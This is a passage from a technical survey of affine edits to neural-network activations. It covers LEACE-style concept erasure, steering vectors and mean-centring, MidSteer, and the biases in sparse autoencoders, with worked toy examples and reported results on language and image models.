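The random control doesn't settle this. Belrose and colleagues describe it as an orthogonal projection and mention no offset, so it may also have moved the mean, with little harm. But in LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions, projecting out 17 random directions, about as many as part-of-speech tags require, would move the mean by only about 6% of its length. Projecting out the part-of-speech directions without an offset could move it much further. Calculating ‖μ − Pμ‖ at each layer would show how far, and LEACE already collects the statistics for it.

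No later experiment appears to have filled in the two missing cells. Dang and Ngo (2026) came closest in *Centered Ablation*. They removed the same single direction with and without an offset and found large differences in the models' outputs, but they edited only the last layer and tested neither LEACE nor SAL. The algebra shows that the offset makes the edit smaller, but it is still unknown how much of LEACE's advantage in language models comes from the offset.

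### Equal means with different spreads

Even a perfect linear eraser can leave a concept easy to read. Suppose the two classes have these activations:

- class 1 is at (12, 0) and (8, 0)
- class 0 is at (11, 0) and (9, 0)

Both means are (10, 0), so the activations linearly guard the concept. LEACE would leave them exactly as they are, because there is no covariance to remove. But class 1 has a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and class 0 has a variance of 1, so the rule

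class 1 if (x₁ − 10)² > 2.5

gets all four points right. The left-hand side is 4 for class 1 and 1 for class 0.

The rule expands to x₁² − 20x₁ + 97.5 > 0, which is an ordinary probe with an intercept on the two inputs x₁ and x₁². The raw squares are 144 and 64 for class 1, and 121 and 81 for class 0, so no single threshold on x₁² separates the classes. A quadratic classifier needs either centred data or a linear term to account for the shared mean.

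A single neuron can turn this difference in spread back into a difference of means. The neuron from the scrubbing example outputs 2 and 0 for class 1, and 1 and 0 for class 0. The class means are 1 and 0.5, so a linear probe on the next layer can do better than chance again. This is another reason concept scrubbing needs a new eraser at each layer.

Real activations behave much like this example. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender accurately after LEACE. Small neural networks trained on the BERT biographies were 99.4% accurate before LEACE and 98.6% accurate after it, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. On GloVe word vectors, such networks still distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE.

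### Oracle LEACE

The research group EleutherAI derived Oracle LEACE, the version that uses each example's true label, by regressing the activations on the labels, keeping the residuals and adding a constant to restore the original mean. For a yes-or-no concept this gives

x′ = x + (π₁ − z)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where z is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0, and π₁ is the fraction of examples in class 1. There is no matrix at all. Each class gets its own offset, and with balanced classes each moves half of the way towards the other. The two offsets average to zero over the dataset, so the shared mean stays in place.

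This is the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness, but it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear network to recover. Suppose an activation is a single number, +1 for nurses and −1 for everyone else, so it contains no information about gender beyond the profession. There are equal numbers of women and men, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The mean activation is then 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men.

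Ordinary LEACE has only one coordinate to work with, so it sends every activation to zero and erases profession along with gender. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.6 from each woman's activation and adds 0.6 to each man's:

| | Nurses | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Men | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Both genders now have a mean of zero, and the sign still gives the profession. But each of the four groups has its own value, so a nonlinear classifier can identify gender every time, up from a best possible accuracy of 80% before the edit. The example also shows the conflict that He and colleagues describe, because the edit keeps the profession signal and creates a difference between women and men within each profession.

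EleutherAI saw the same effect in preliminary experiments, where deep networks trained from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information in this way, because it computes its output from the activation alone. EleutherAI therefore recommends the oracle version mainly for frozen networks, which can't adapt to the traces it leaves.

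### Keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE makes the smallest edit, but a small edit can still remove the part of an activation needed for a particular task. Holstege and colleagues propose an eraser called SPLICE, whose matrix P must send the covariance with the concept to zero, as in LEACE, and also leave the covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Among the matrices that do both, SPLICE uses the one with the smallest mean squared edit.

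For example, let the covariance with the concept be (1, 0) and the covariance with the task be (1, 1). An orthogonal projection that removes (1, 0) turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which halves its squared length. The matrix that sends (u, v) to (v, v) removes (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. If the two covariances were parallel, no matrix could remove the first and leave the second unchanged.

The offset is the same as in LEACE, b = μ − Pμ, because the argument for it works with any matrix.

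The second condition matters most when the task and the concept are strongly associated. Holstege and colleagues selected biographies so that 90% of professors were men and 90% of the others were women. LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the professor label, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLICE keeps all of it by design. It must also leave gender differences within the two groups, by He and colleagues' theorem.

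Holstege and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes about professions from Llama models while keeping facts. They compared the odds of "he" and "she" as the next word after prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for plumber) and a factual score (high for waiter, low for waitress). For each score, the table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise multiplies the odds of "he". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

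| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

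All three erasers remove most of the stereotype's influence, and SPLICE keeps more of the factual influence than the other two. In both Llama 2 models, SPLICE makes the factual score more influential than it was originally. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of only the last, the factual factor rose to 78.17. Preserving a covariance at the edited layer evidently doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. On another task, with 40 professions, SPLICE's accuracy fell as they edited more layers.

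Any eraser that removes all covariance can also remove too much when the concept has many dimensions. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four factors whose correlations with an expert's description of the same data are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The covariance matrix has rank four, so exact erasure deletes all four factors, including the two that the expert's description barely captures. The paper's method removes only directions whose correlation reaches a threshold, such as 0.5, and so gives up the guarantee of exact erasure. It subtracts the training mean without adding it back, which is harmless because the layers that read the result are trained along with it.

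### When the choice of projection stops mattering

LEACE, SAL and SPLICE remove exactly the same directions but map the activations to different points. Holstege and colleagues prove that, because the removed directions are the same, a linear classifier refitted afterwards makes the same predictions whichever method was used, provided there is no penalty on its weights and the loss has a unique minimum.

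Let P and Q be two projections that send the same directions to zero. The difference x − Px is one of those directions, because P(x − Px) = 0, so Q sends it to zero as well. Therefore

Qx = Q(Px).

The outputs of P and Q can each be computed from the other, so a linear classifier on one can reproduce every score of a linear classifier on the other by changing its weights. An intercept, if the classifier has one, also absorbs any difference in offset.

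The correlated dataset used earlier shows both cases. Its points are (12, 1) and (10, −1) for class 1, and (10, 1) and (8, −1) for class 0. Suppose the task is to predict the sign of the second coordinate, and the existing classifier does this with the score x₁ − 10:

| Original point | Original score | Score after orthogonal projection with offset | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
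| (10, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (10, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (8, −1) | −2 | 0 | −1 |

A frozen classifier becomes useless after the orthogonal projection and perfect after LEACE. Refitting the classifier removes this difference, because both edits keep the second coordinate.

Holstege and colleagues found the same pattern across all 28 professions. When they kept the last layer frozen, accuracy was 81.3% without erasure, 81.1% with LEACE or SPLICE and 78.4% with SAL. When they refitted the layer, all three erasers gave 81.5–81.6%. They used a penalty, so the theorem didn't strictly apply. On the professor task, where the association was stronger, a penalty made the erasers differ, but the differences disappeared as they reduced the penalty.

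The offset and the whitening therefore mainly help people who edit a frozen network. Someone who plans to refit a linear classifier with an intercept and little or no regularization could use SAL without an offset and lose nothing.

### Matching whole distributions

An eraser has to match more than the means to stop nonlinear classifiers. One intermediate step removes everything a quadratic classifier could use, such as the difference in variance in the example above. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested this by training image classifiers on edited data. LEACE made the classes harder to learn for every architecture. The quadratic version, QLEACE, generally slowed simple feedforward networks further. ConvNeXt, a more complex image network, learned the classes more easily after QLEACE than after any other kind of erasure.

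Saillenfest and Lemberger instead try to make the classes' entire distributions indistinguishable. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of points within classes with that of points in different classes. With their similarity measure, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical.

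The edit replaces x with Px and adds no offset. An offset wouldn't affect the erasure, because the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to both. It would affect a frozen network, because the projection alone moves the mean. If the removed directions were random relative to the mean, keeping 250 of BERT's 768 dimensions would move it by about 82% of its length. Saillenfest and Lemberger train new classifiers after the edit, so they don't need to correct for this shift.

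They also tried a two-stage version, which first makes the class means equal with an orthogonal form of LEACE and then applies LEOPARD to what is left. The table gives results on the BERT biographies, with small neural networks as classifiers.

| Edit | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD alone | 250 | 88.2% | 77.4% |
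| Two-stage LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Two-stage LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the most common class | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 250 dimensions, matching the means before applying LEOPARD reduced gender accuracy by 28 points more than LEOPARD alone. Identical distributions always have equal means, but training makes the distributions only approximately identical, so LEOPARD alone leaves some of the difference in means. Matching the means is therefore a useful first step even against nonlinear classifiers.

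Profession accuracy falls much more than it does with linear erasure. It drops by about ten points when gender accuracy is reduced to 59.7%, and by about 26 points when gender accuracy is brought close to chance. The two-stage version with 250 dimensions also reduced the true-positive-rate gap of newly trained profession classifiers from 0.156 to 0.106. This reduction survives retraining, unlike the gap of 0.084 that LEACE achieved with its original classifier.

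LEOPARD has no theorems like those for LEACE, so the evidence for it is only that the particular classifiers tested failed to recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an encoder and decoder and offers a guarantee against nonlinear classifiers, but the guarantee holds only if the encoder's output is statistically independent of the concept.

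## Affine edits that steer a concept instead of removing it

Erasing toxicity from a language model's activations doesn't necessarily make its text less toxic. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out that the model may lose the ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, and could then write more of it. Steering instead pushes activations towards a chosen concept, usually by adding a vector v with some strength k:

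x′ = x + kv.

Adding a steering vector v to an activation is an affine edit whose matrix is the identity and whose offset is v. This can cause problems if v contains part of the shared mean.

### Mean-centring

The simplest steering vector is the average activation over a dataset of examples of the desired behaviour. In the decomposition by Jorgensen and colleagues from the first section, this average is αf + b, where f is the behaviour's direction and b is common to all activations. Adding the average to the network's activations therefore shifts them along b as well as f.

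The damage depends on where the shared mean lies. In the four-point dataset, class 1 has mean (11, 0) and the difference of means is (2, 0), so adding the class 1 mean pushes in the right direction but 5.5 times too far. If we move the points so that their shared mean is (0, 10), class 1 has mean (1, 10). This vector is 84 degrees from the concept direction, and a smaller steering strength can't correct the angle.

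In December 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues proposed mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation over general training text. They tested it on 200 short stories in each of three genres, all written by GPT-3.5. They averaged GPT-2 XL's layer 29 activations over each genre and found the vocabulary tokens that best matched the result. Without centring, the top five were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the lists included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

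That experiment only reads the vectors. Three others used them for steering:

- **Genre.** GPT-2 Small continued stories while a centred vector pushed it towards another genre. Words typical of the new genre became more common and words typical of the old one rarer.
- **Toxicity.** GPT-2 Small completed 95 toxic comments. A centred vector from 500 loving texts gave less toxic and more positive completions than the same vector without centring. It also beat a vector made by contrasting the prompts "Love" and "Hate".
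- **Simple tasks.** Vectors averaged over examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, made GPT-J-6B perform the task without examples. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and the strength of a layer's shared component did not seem to predict whether centring would help there.

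### Why a difference of means needs no centring

As shown earlier, a steering vector made by subtracting one class mean from another leaves out whatever the classes share. This also works when different kinds of input have very different means. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that generate both text and images and whose text and image activations lie in separate regions. They averaged the differences within 100 matched pairs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", which cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, vectors from text had 84% as much effect on images as vectors from images did, and vectors from images had 74% as much effect on text as vectors from text did. Steering text with an average over happy images alone would also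 have added the mean image activation.

Mean-centring gives the same direction as a difference of means if the general text consists of just the two classes. The shared mean is then π₁μ₁ + π₀μ₀, so

μ₁ − μ = π₀(μ₁ − μ₀).

Usually the general text is more varied. GPT-3.5's fantasy stories differ from web text in genre, in being stories and in being written by GPT-3.5, and the centred vector includes all three differences. The choice of centre therefore affects the vector's meaning as well as its length.

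Recent studies choose the centre with this in mind. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies the same construction to a Gemma model. The replication averages activations over stories about each emotion and subtracts the grand mean over all 171 emotions, which removes whatever emotional stories have in common. It then projects out the main directions of variation in neutral text.

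*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres activations on the average of the class means, so the centre doesn't shift towards a class with more examples. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a 2025 method that subtracts the mean over neutral prompts, then weights each example by how strongly the model associates it with one concept rather than the other. The method takes a difference, but the choice of centre can still affect the result, because a constant cancels only if the weights on the two sides have the same total.

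The centre also cancels again when someone steers from one concept to another. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) proves this for its own vectors, each of which is a conditional mean minus the global mean. Subtracting one vector from another cancels the global mean and leaves the difference between the two conditional means.

### The smallest edit that moves one class onto another

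Singh and colleagues asked which affine edit moves the mean of one class onto the mean of another with the least change. They edit only the source class, here class 0, and leave class 1 alone. The edit Ax + b must satisfy

Aμ₀ + b = μ₁.

They solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but the argument used for LEACE's offset also works. If x̃ is an activation's deviation from μ₀, the same split into two parts gives

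mean squared edit = average of ‖Ax̃ − x̃‖² + ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖².

The constraint fixes the second term, so the best edit minimizes the first. The first term is zero when A is the identity, and the constraint then gives b = μ₁ − μ₀. The best edit is therefore a translation by the difference of means, which justifies the usual steering vector at a strength of 1. If class 0 doesn't vary in some directions, other choices of A do equally well, but they have the same effect on every activation in the class.

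LEACE uses a matrix to remove the concept and an offset to keep the mean in place, while this edit uses only an offset. Both edits make the class means equal, so both achieve linear guardedness. EleutherAI's Oracle LEACE, derived at about the same time, also translates each class, but the class means meet at the shared mean instead of at μ₁.

According to EleutherAI, another reason to move along the difference of means is that this direction is optimal in the worst case. With the usual losses, any linear probe that beats a constant guess must give class 1 a higher average score than class 0. Adding μ₁ − μ₀ therefore raises the score of every such probe.

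The translation itself needs no reference point, but deciding when to apply it does. During text generation nobody knows the true class of an activation, so Singh and colleagues edit only those closer to μ₀ than to μ₁. Comparing the two squared distances shows that this happens when

(μ₁ − μ₀)·x < (μ₁ − μ₀)·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

This is a difference-of-means probe with its threshold at the midpoint, so it depends on the shared mean in the usual way.

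### Matching covariances as well as means

A translation doesn't change the spread of a class, so a nonlinear classifier may still tell the edited class from the other. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second edit, which also gives class 0 the covariance of class 1. With covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁, both invertible, the smallest such edit has

A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2) and b = μ₁ − Aμ₀.

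The edit subtracts μ₀, applies A to the deviations and adds μ₁. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations.

In the previous section's example with equal means and different spreads, the first coordinate is 12 or 8 for class 1 and 11 or 9 for class 0. Translating by the difference of means does nothing, because the difference is zero. The second edit has A = 2 and b = 10 − 20 = −10, which sends 11 to 12 and 9 to 8, so the classes coincide. Without the offset, class 0 would land at 22 and 18.

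The formula is also the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions, meaning it moves one onto the other with the least overall movement. For other distributions, it matches only the means and covariances. *DiMaS* (2026) extends the idea to models that control robots. It learns a transport map between two sets of activations and uses a classifier to determine when to apply it.

Singh and colleagues tested both edits on the biographies used to evaluate LEACE. They moved activations from men's biographies towards those from women's, using a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy to choose which activations to edit. They then trained a new classifier to predict professions. The gap is again the difference in true-positive rate between women and men.

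| Model | Edit | Gap | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.155 | 79.9% |
| BERT | LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% |
| BERT | translation | 0.141 | 79.7% |
| BERT | means and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | none | 0.168 | 67.6% |
| GPT-2 | LEACE | 0.093 | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | translation | 0.094 | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | means and covariances | 0.070 | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 0.143 | 78.6% |
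| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | translation | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | means and covariances | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Translation and LEACE give almost the same gap, as one might expect, since both only equalise means. Matching covariances reduces the gap further in every model but lowers accuracy by about a point. It also reduces clustering by gender, so that about 52% of an activation's 128 nearest neighbours share its gender label, as expected by chance.

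Matching covariances doesn't always help. In an experiment on dialect bias in sentiment classification, translation alone gave the smaller gap in seven of ten datasets.

Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large away from generating toxic text. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt, recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one and averaged these scores over prompts. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

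| Edit | Activations edited | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 22.6 |
| Translation | closer to the toxic mean | 0.33 | 22.7 |
| Translation | all | 0.28 | 23.7 |
| Means and covariances | closer to the toxic mean | 0.29 | 24.2 |
| Means and covariances | all | 0.17 | 54.0 |

Applying the translation to all activations does little harm, but applying the covariance edit to all of them more than doubles the perplexity, probably because the edit's matrix is designed to reshape deviations from the toxic mean, and harmless activations deviate from that mean in other ways. DExperts reached a maximum toxicity of 0.21 and lost less fluency than the covariance edit on all activations, but it needs extra fine-tuned models.

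### From erasing a concept to switching it

Steering can also remove a concept, usually by subtracting an activation's component along the concept vector. If s is the difference of means d = μ₁ − μ₀ rescaled to length 1, this edit maps an activation x to x − s(s·x). *MidSteer* proves that the edit equals LEACE for data with zero mean and identity covariance.

To see what each assumption does, it helps to write the earlier two-class formula for LEACE more compactly, as *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) does:

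r(x) = x − d × q·(x − μ), where q = Σ⁻¹d/(d·Σ⁻¹d).

The two edits agree if and only if q is parallel to d and the shared mean μ is perpendicular to d. Identity covariance guarantees the first condition and zero mean guarantees the second, but slightly weaker assumptions are enough. The four-point dataset has identity covariance, so the edits differ only because of its mean.

The number q·(x − μ) is the activation's position along d, measured from the shared mean. LEACE subtracts this multiple of d. Subtracting it twice reverses the concept, and *MidSteer* calls the resulting edit LEACE-Switch. LEACE-Switch is the affine map with the smallest mean squared edit that satisfies

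Cov(Ax + b, Z) = −Cov(x, Z),

where Z is the concept label. Its offset is again b = μ − Aμ.

More generally, we can subtract β times the position, with β = 1 for erasure and β = 2 for reversal. *MidSteer* describes the offset as "unaffected" by β. The formula μ − Aμ is the same for every β, but its value changes. For the four points, it is (10, 0) for erasure and (20, 0) for reversal. Keeping the offset at (10, 0) for reversal would send 11 to −1 and 9 to 1.

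### MidSteer

Reversal affects both classes. If a user wants an image model to draw motorcycles when asked for horses, reversal also turns motorcycles into horses. It also assumes that every example belongs to one of the two concepts. The MidSteer edit avoids both problems by using separate labels, Z₁ for the source concept and Z₂ for the target. It minimises the average of ‖Ax + b − x‖² subject to

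Cov(Ax + b, Z₁) = Cov(x, Z₂).

Let C₁ and C₂ be the covariances of the activations with Z₁ and Z₂, and let W be the whitening matrix. The solution is

A = I + W⁺(WC₂ − WC₁)(WC₁)⁺W and b = μ − Aμ,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. For one pair of concepts this simplifies to

x + (C₂ − C₁) × q·(x − μ), where q = Σ⁻¹C₁/(C₁·Σ⁻¹C₁).

The edit measures how much of the source concept an activation contains, relative to the shared mean. It removes that amount of C₁ and adds the same amount of C₂. If C₂ is zero, the edit is LEACE. If the two concepts together cover the whole dataset, C₂ = −C₁ and the edit is LEACE-Switch.

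For example, take four equally common activations: horses at (12, 10), motorcycles at (10, 12), and two unrelated concepts at (8, 10) and (10, 8). The shared mean is (10, 10), and the edit works out as

x + (−1, 1) × (x₁ − 10).

The edit sends horses to (10, 12), where the motorcycles are, and leaves motorcycles in place. Without the offset, horses would land at (0, 22). One unrelated concept stays at (10, 8), but the other has less of the horse direction than average, so it moves from (8, 10) to (10, 8). An affine map can't move horses without also moving concepts on the opposite side of the mean.

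*MidSteer* reports such a test on the image model SDXL. The scores measure how well the images match the word "motorcycle". FID measures how much a set of images changed, so it should be low for motorcycles and cows.

| Edit | Match on horse prompts | Match on motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycles | FID, cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Subtracting twice the component | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
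| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three edits turn horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer leaves motorcycles unchanged. This difference comes from the constraint, not the offset, since LEACE-Switch also has an offset. LEACE-Switch changes cows less than plain subtraction does, which could be due to either the offset or the whitening, since it adds both.

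Results on safety-related concepts were mixed. When steering Llama 2 7B from toxicity to helpfulness, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing helpfulness. LEACE-Switch got no lower than 0.339, and plain steering barely changed the score. But on Qwen2.5 14B, MidSteer's scores ranged from 0.245 to 0.284 depending on the strength, compared with 0.265 for the unedited model. In SDXL, MidSteer reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while plain steering reduced it only to 20.8. Plain steering was slightly better at producing peaceful images (96.5 against 94.0).

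These edits add no computation at inference, because the user can multiply the matrix into the weights of the layer before it and add the offset to that layer's bias. If the layer has no bias, the user has to add one.

### Three edits of the four-point dataset

The four points show which edits need a reference point. None of the edits below changes the second coordinate, so the table gives only the first coordinate of each result.

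| Edit | Matrix | Offset | Class 1, originally at 11 | Class 0, originally at 9 | Offset if all points move by +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate class 0 to class 1 | identity | (2, 0) | 11 (not edited) | 11 | (2, 0) |
| Erase the concept | diag(0, 1) | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | (12, 0) |
| Reverse the concept | diag(−1, 1) | (20, 0) | 9 | 11 | (24, 0) |

The last column follows from a general rule. If every activation moves by a vector Δ, the matching edit subtracts Δ, applies the old map and adds Δ back:

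A(x − Δ) + b + Δ.

The offset therefore changes by Δ − AΔ. This is zero for every Δ only if A is the identity, so a translation is the only affine edit whose offset does not depend on where the data are.

Erasure sends both classes to the same place whichever reference point we choose, but reversal swaps them exactly only if we measure from the midpoint between their means. If 90% of the examples are from class 0, the shared mean is at 9.2, and LEACE-Switch moves class 1 from 11 to 7.4, past class 0's old position, and class 0 only from 9 to 9.4. This satisfies the covariance constraint with the smallest average edit. Measuring from the midpoint, 10, swaps the classes exactly but requires a larger average edit.

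Suppose all four points move by +2 and nobody updates the offsets. Erasure sends both classes to 10, which still removes the concept but leaves the activations 2 units below their new mean. Reversal sends class 1 to 7 and class 0 to 9, instead of 11 and 13. The translation still moves class 0 from 11 to 13, onto class 1. But if an old midpoint threshold of 10 decides which activations to edit, class 0 is now above it, so the translation is never applied.

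## The pre-encoder bias and the geometric median in sparse autoencoders

Erasers and steering edits get their offsets from formulas, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its offsets by gradient descent, so their initial values also matter. An SAE usually has a vector that it subtracts from each activation before encoding and adds back after decoding, and a separate number for each latent. Since 2023, researchers have handled the vector in at least four ways, mostly without testing the alternatives.

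### Biases in a linear autoencoder

Autoencoders are much older than SAEs. The simplest kind encodes an activation x as a shorter vector, W_e x + b_e, and decodes this to W_d(W_e x + b_e) + b_d. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the mean squared difference between the output and x.

Multiplying out gives Px + c, where P = W_d W_e and c = W_d b_e + b_d. The mean squared error of this affine map is what the LEACE section called the mean squared edit, so the same argument gives the best offset, c = μ − Pμ. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the biases b_e = −W_e μ and b_d = μ achieve the minimum. With these values, the autoencoder subtracts the mean, encodes, decodes and adds the mean back. They credit Bourlard and Kamp (1988) with a simpler version of the proof.

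The biases affect the output only through c, so other pairs work equally well, such as b_e = 0 and b_d = μ − Pμ. A linear autoencoder therefore needs only one of its two biases.

Suppose the code is a single number for each point in the correlated dataset from earlier sections, (12, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (8, −1). Without biases, the best direction for the code is within a degree of the direction of the shared mean, (10, 0), and the mean squared error is 0.99. With biases, the best direction is the one along which the centred points vary most, 32 degrees from the direction of the mean, and the error falls to 0.38.

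### Why sparse codes need an encoder bias

The two biases are no longer interchangeable once a nonlinear function acts on the code. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit of the code is active only when its score, w·x + b_e, is positive.

Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, show why the encoder bias is still needed when the data are centred. On centred data, the average of w·x is zero for any weights. If the scores are spread symmetrically around zero, a unit without a bias is active on half of all inputs. For such a unit to be active on only 1% of inputs, its positive scores would have to be 99 times as large, on average, as its negative ones. Limits on the size of the weights restrict how far training can push the scores toward this imbalance. A bias can make the unit sparse directly.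 For example, if the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, b_e = −2.33 makes the unit active on 1% of inputs.

A second analysis asks whether a constant in the data prevents an encoder from finding the right sparse code. Suppose each activation is x = Wᵀh + b₀, where the rows of W are dictionary entries, h contains non-negative amounts that are mostly zero, and b₀ is a fixed vector. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, point out that if an encoder with bias b recovers h when b₀ is zero, then an encoder with bias b − Wb₀ recovers it for any b₀. The new term cancels the constant exactly. They also prove that the encoder

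ĥᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − μ) + mean(hᵢ))

approximately recovers h if the dictionary entries have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The approximation improves as h becomes sparser.

This encoder centres the data and then adds a bias for each unit, because subtracting μ removes both the constant b₀ and the average contribution of h. The original four points, (11, ±1) and (9, ±1), equal (9, −1) plus 0 or 2 in each coordinate, so b₀ is (9, −1), while the shared mean μ is (10, 0). For the activation (11, −1), subtracting the mean gives (1, −1), and adding the average contribution, 1, to each entry gives the correct code, (2, 0).

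The bias in this formula is positive, whereas the sparsity argument led to a negative one. The difference comes from the assumption that dictionary entries are nearly perpendicular. An SAE's dictionary usually has many more entries than an activation has coordinates, so entries overlap, and a latent may need a lower bias to stay inactive when the activation contains an entry similar to its own.

### The equations of 2023

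Researchers at Anthropic made SAEs a standard tool of interpretability in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained them on the outputs of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The neurons apply ReLU, so the mean activation is positive for every neuron that is ever active. The SAE processes an activation x in three steps:

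1. Subtract the pre-encoder bias: x̄ = x − b_d.
2. Compute the latents: f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e).
3. Reconstruct the activation: x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The columns of W_d are the dictionary entries, each with length 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' values. The second term encourages most latents to be zero.

The vector b_d has one entry per neuron and sets the reference point, so the reconstruction is b_d when no latent is active. The encoder bias b_e has one entry per latent, which sets that latent's threshold. Latent i is active when wᵢ·(x − b_d) exceeds −b_e,ᵢ, so lowering b_e,ᵢ makes latent i active less often. Changing b_d shifts the reconstruction and can shift the scores of all latents.

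The best value of b_d is not generally the mean. If we hold the latents' values fixed and choose the final offset by least squares, we get

b_d = μ − W_d mean(f),

which is the regression intercept again. Latents are never negative, so their average contribution usually isn't zero. The next table compares three reference points for the four-point dataset, using dictionary entries of length 1 along the coordinate axes and exact reconstruction.

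| Reference point | Entries needed | Average number of active latents | Average sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| (10, 0), the mean | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (9, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With zero as the reference point, one latent has to supply the constant on every input, which makes the penalty more than five times as large as with the mean. The mean doesn't need that latent, but it needs separate latents for "above average" and "below average" in each coordinate. The corner (9, −1) needs only one latent per coordinate, which is zero when the concept is absent. It gives the same penalty as the mean with half as many active latents. The mean may therefore be a sensible place to start, but moving away from it during training can be an improvement.

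### The evidence for the pre-encoder bias

Bricken and colleagues added the pre-encoder bias after experiments on toy problems whose data included a constant. Their SAEs failed to produce the "bounce plots" they were looking for until they added a learned bias to both the encoder's input and the decoder's output. They then tied the two biases, so that the SAE subtracts a vector from its input and adds the same vector back to its output.

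They list the term first among changes sorted by rough importance but give no figures for its effect. They explain that they made the changes at different stages of the project and that the changes can interact, so they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time).

Four months later, the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described a side effect. Most latents in the widest dictionaries were active extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had found in a replication that the encoder weights of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, even in SAEs trained from different random starts, while their dictionary entries looked random.

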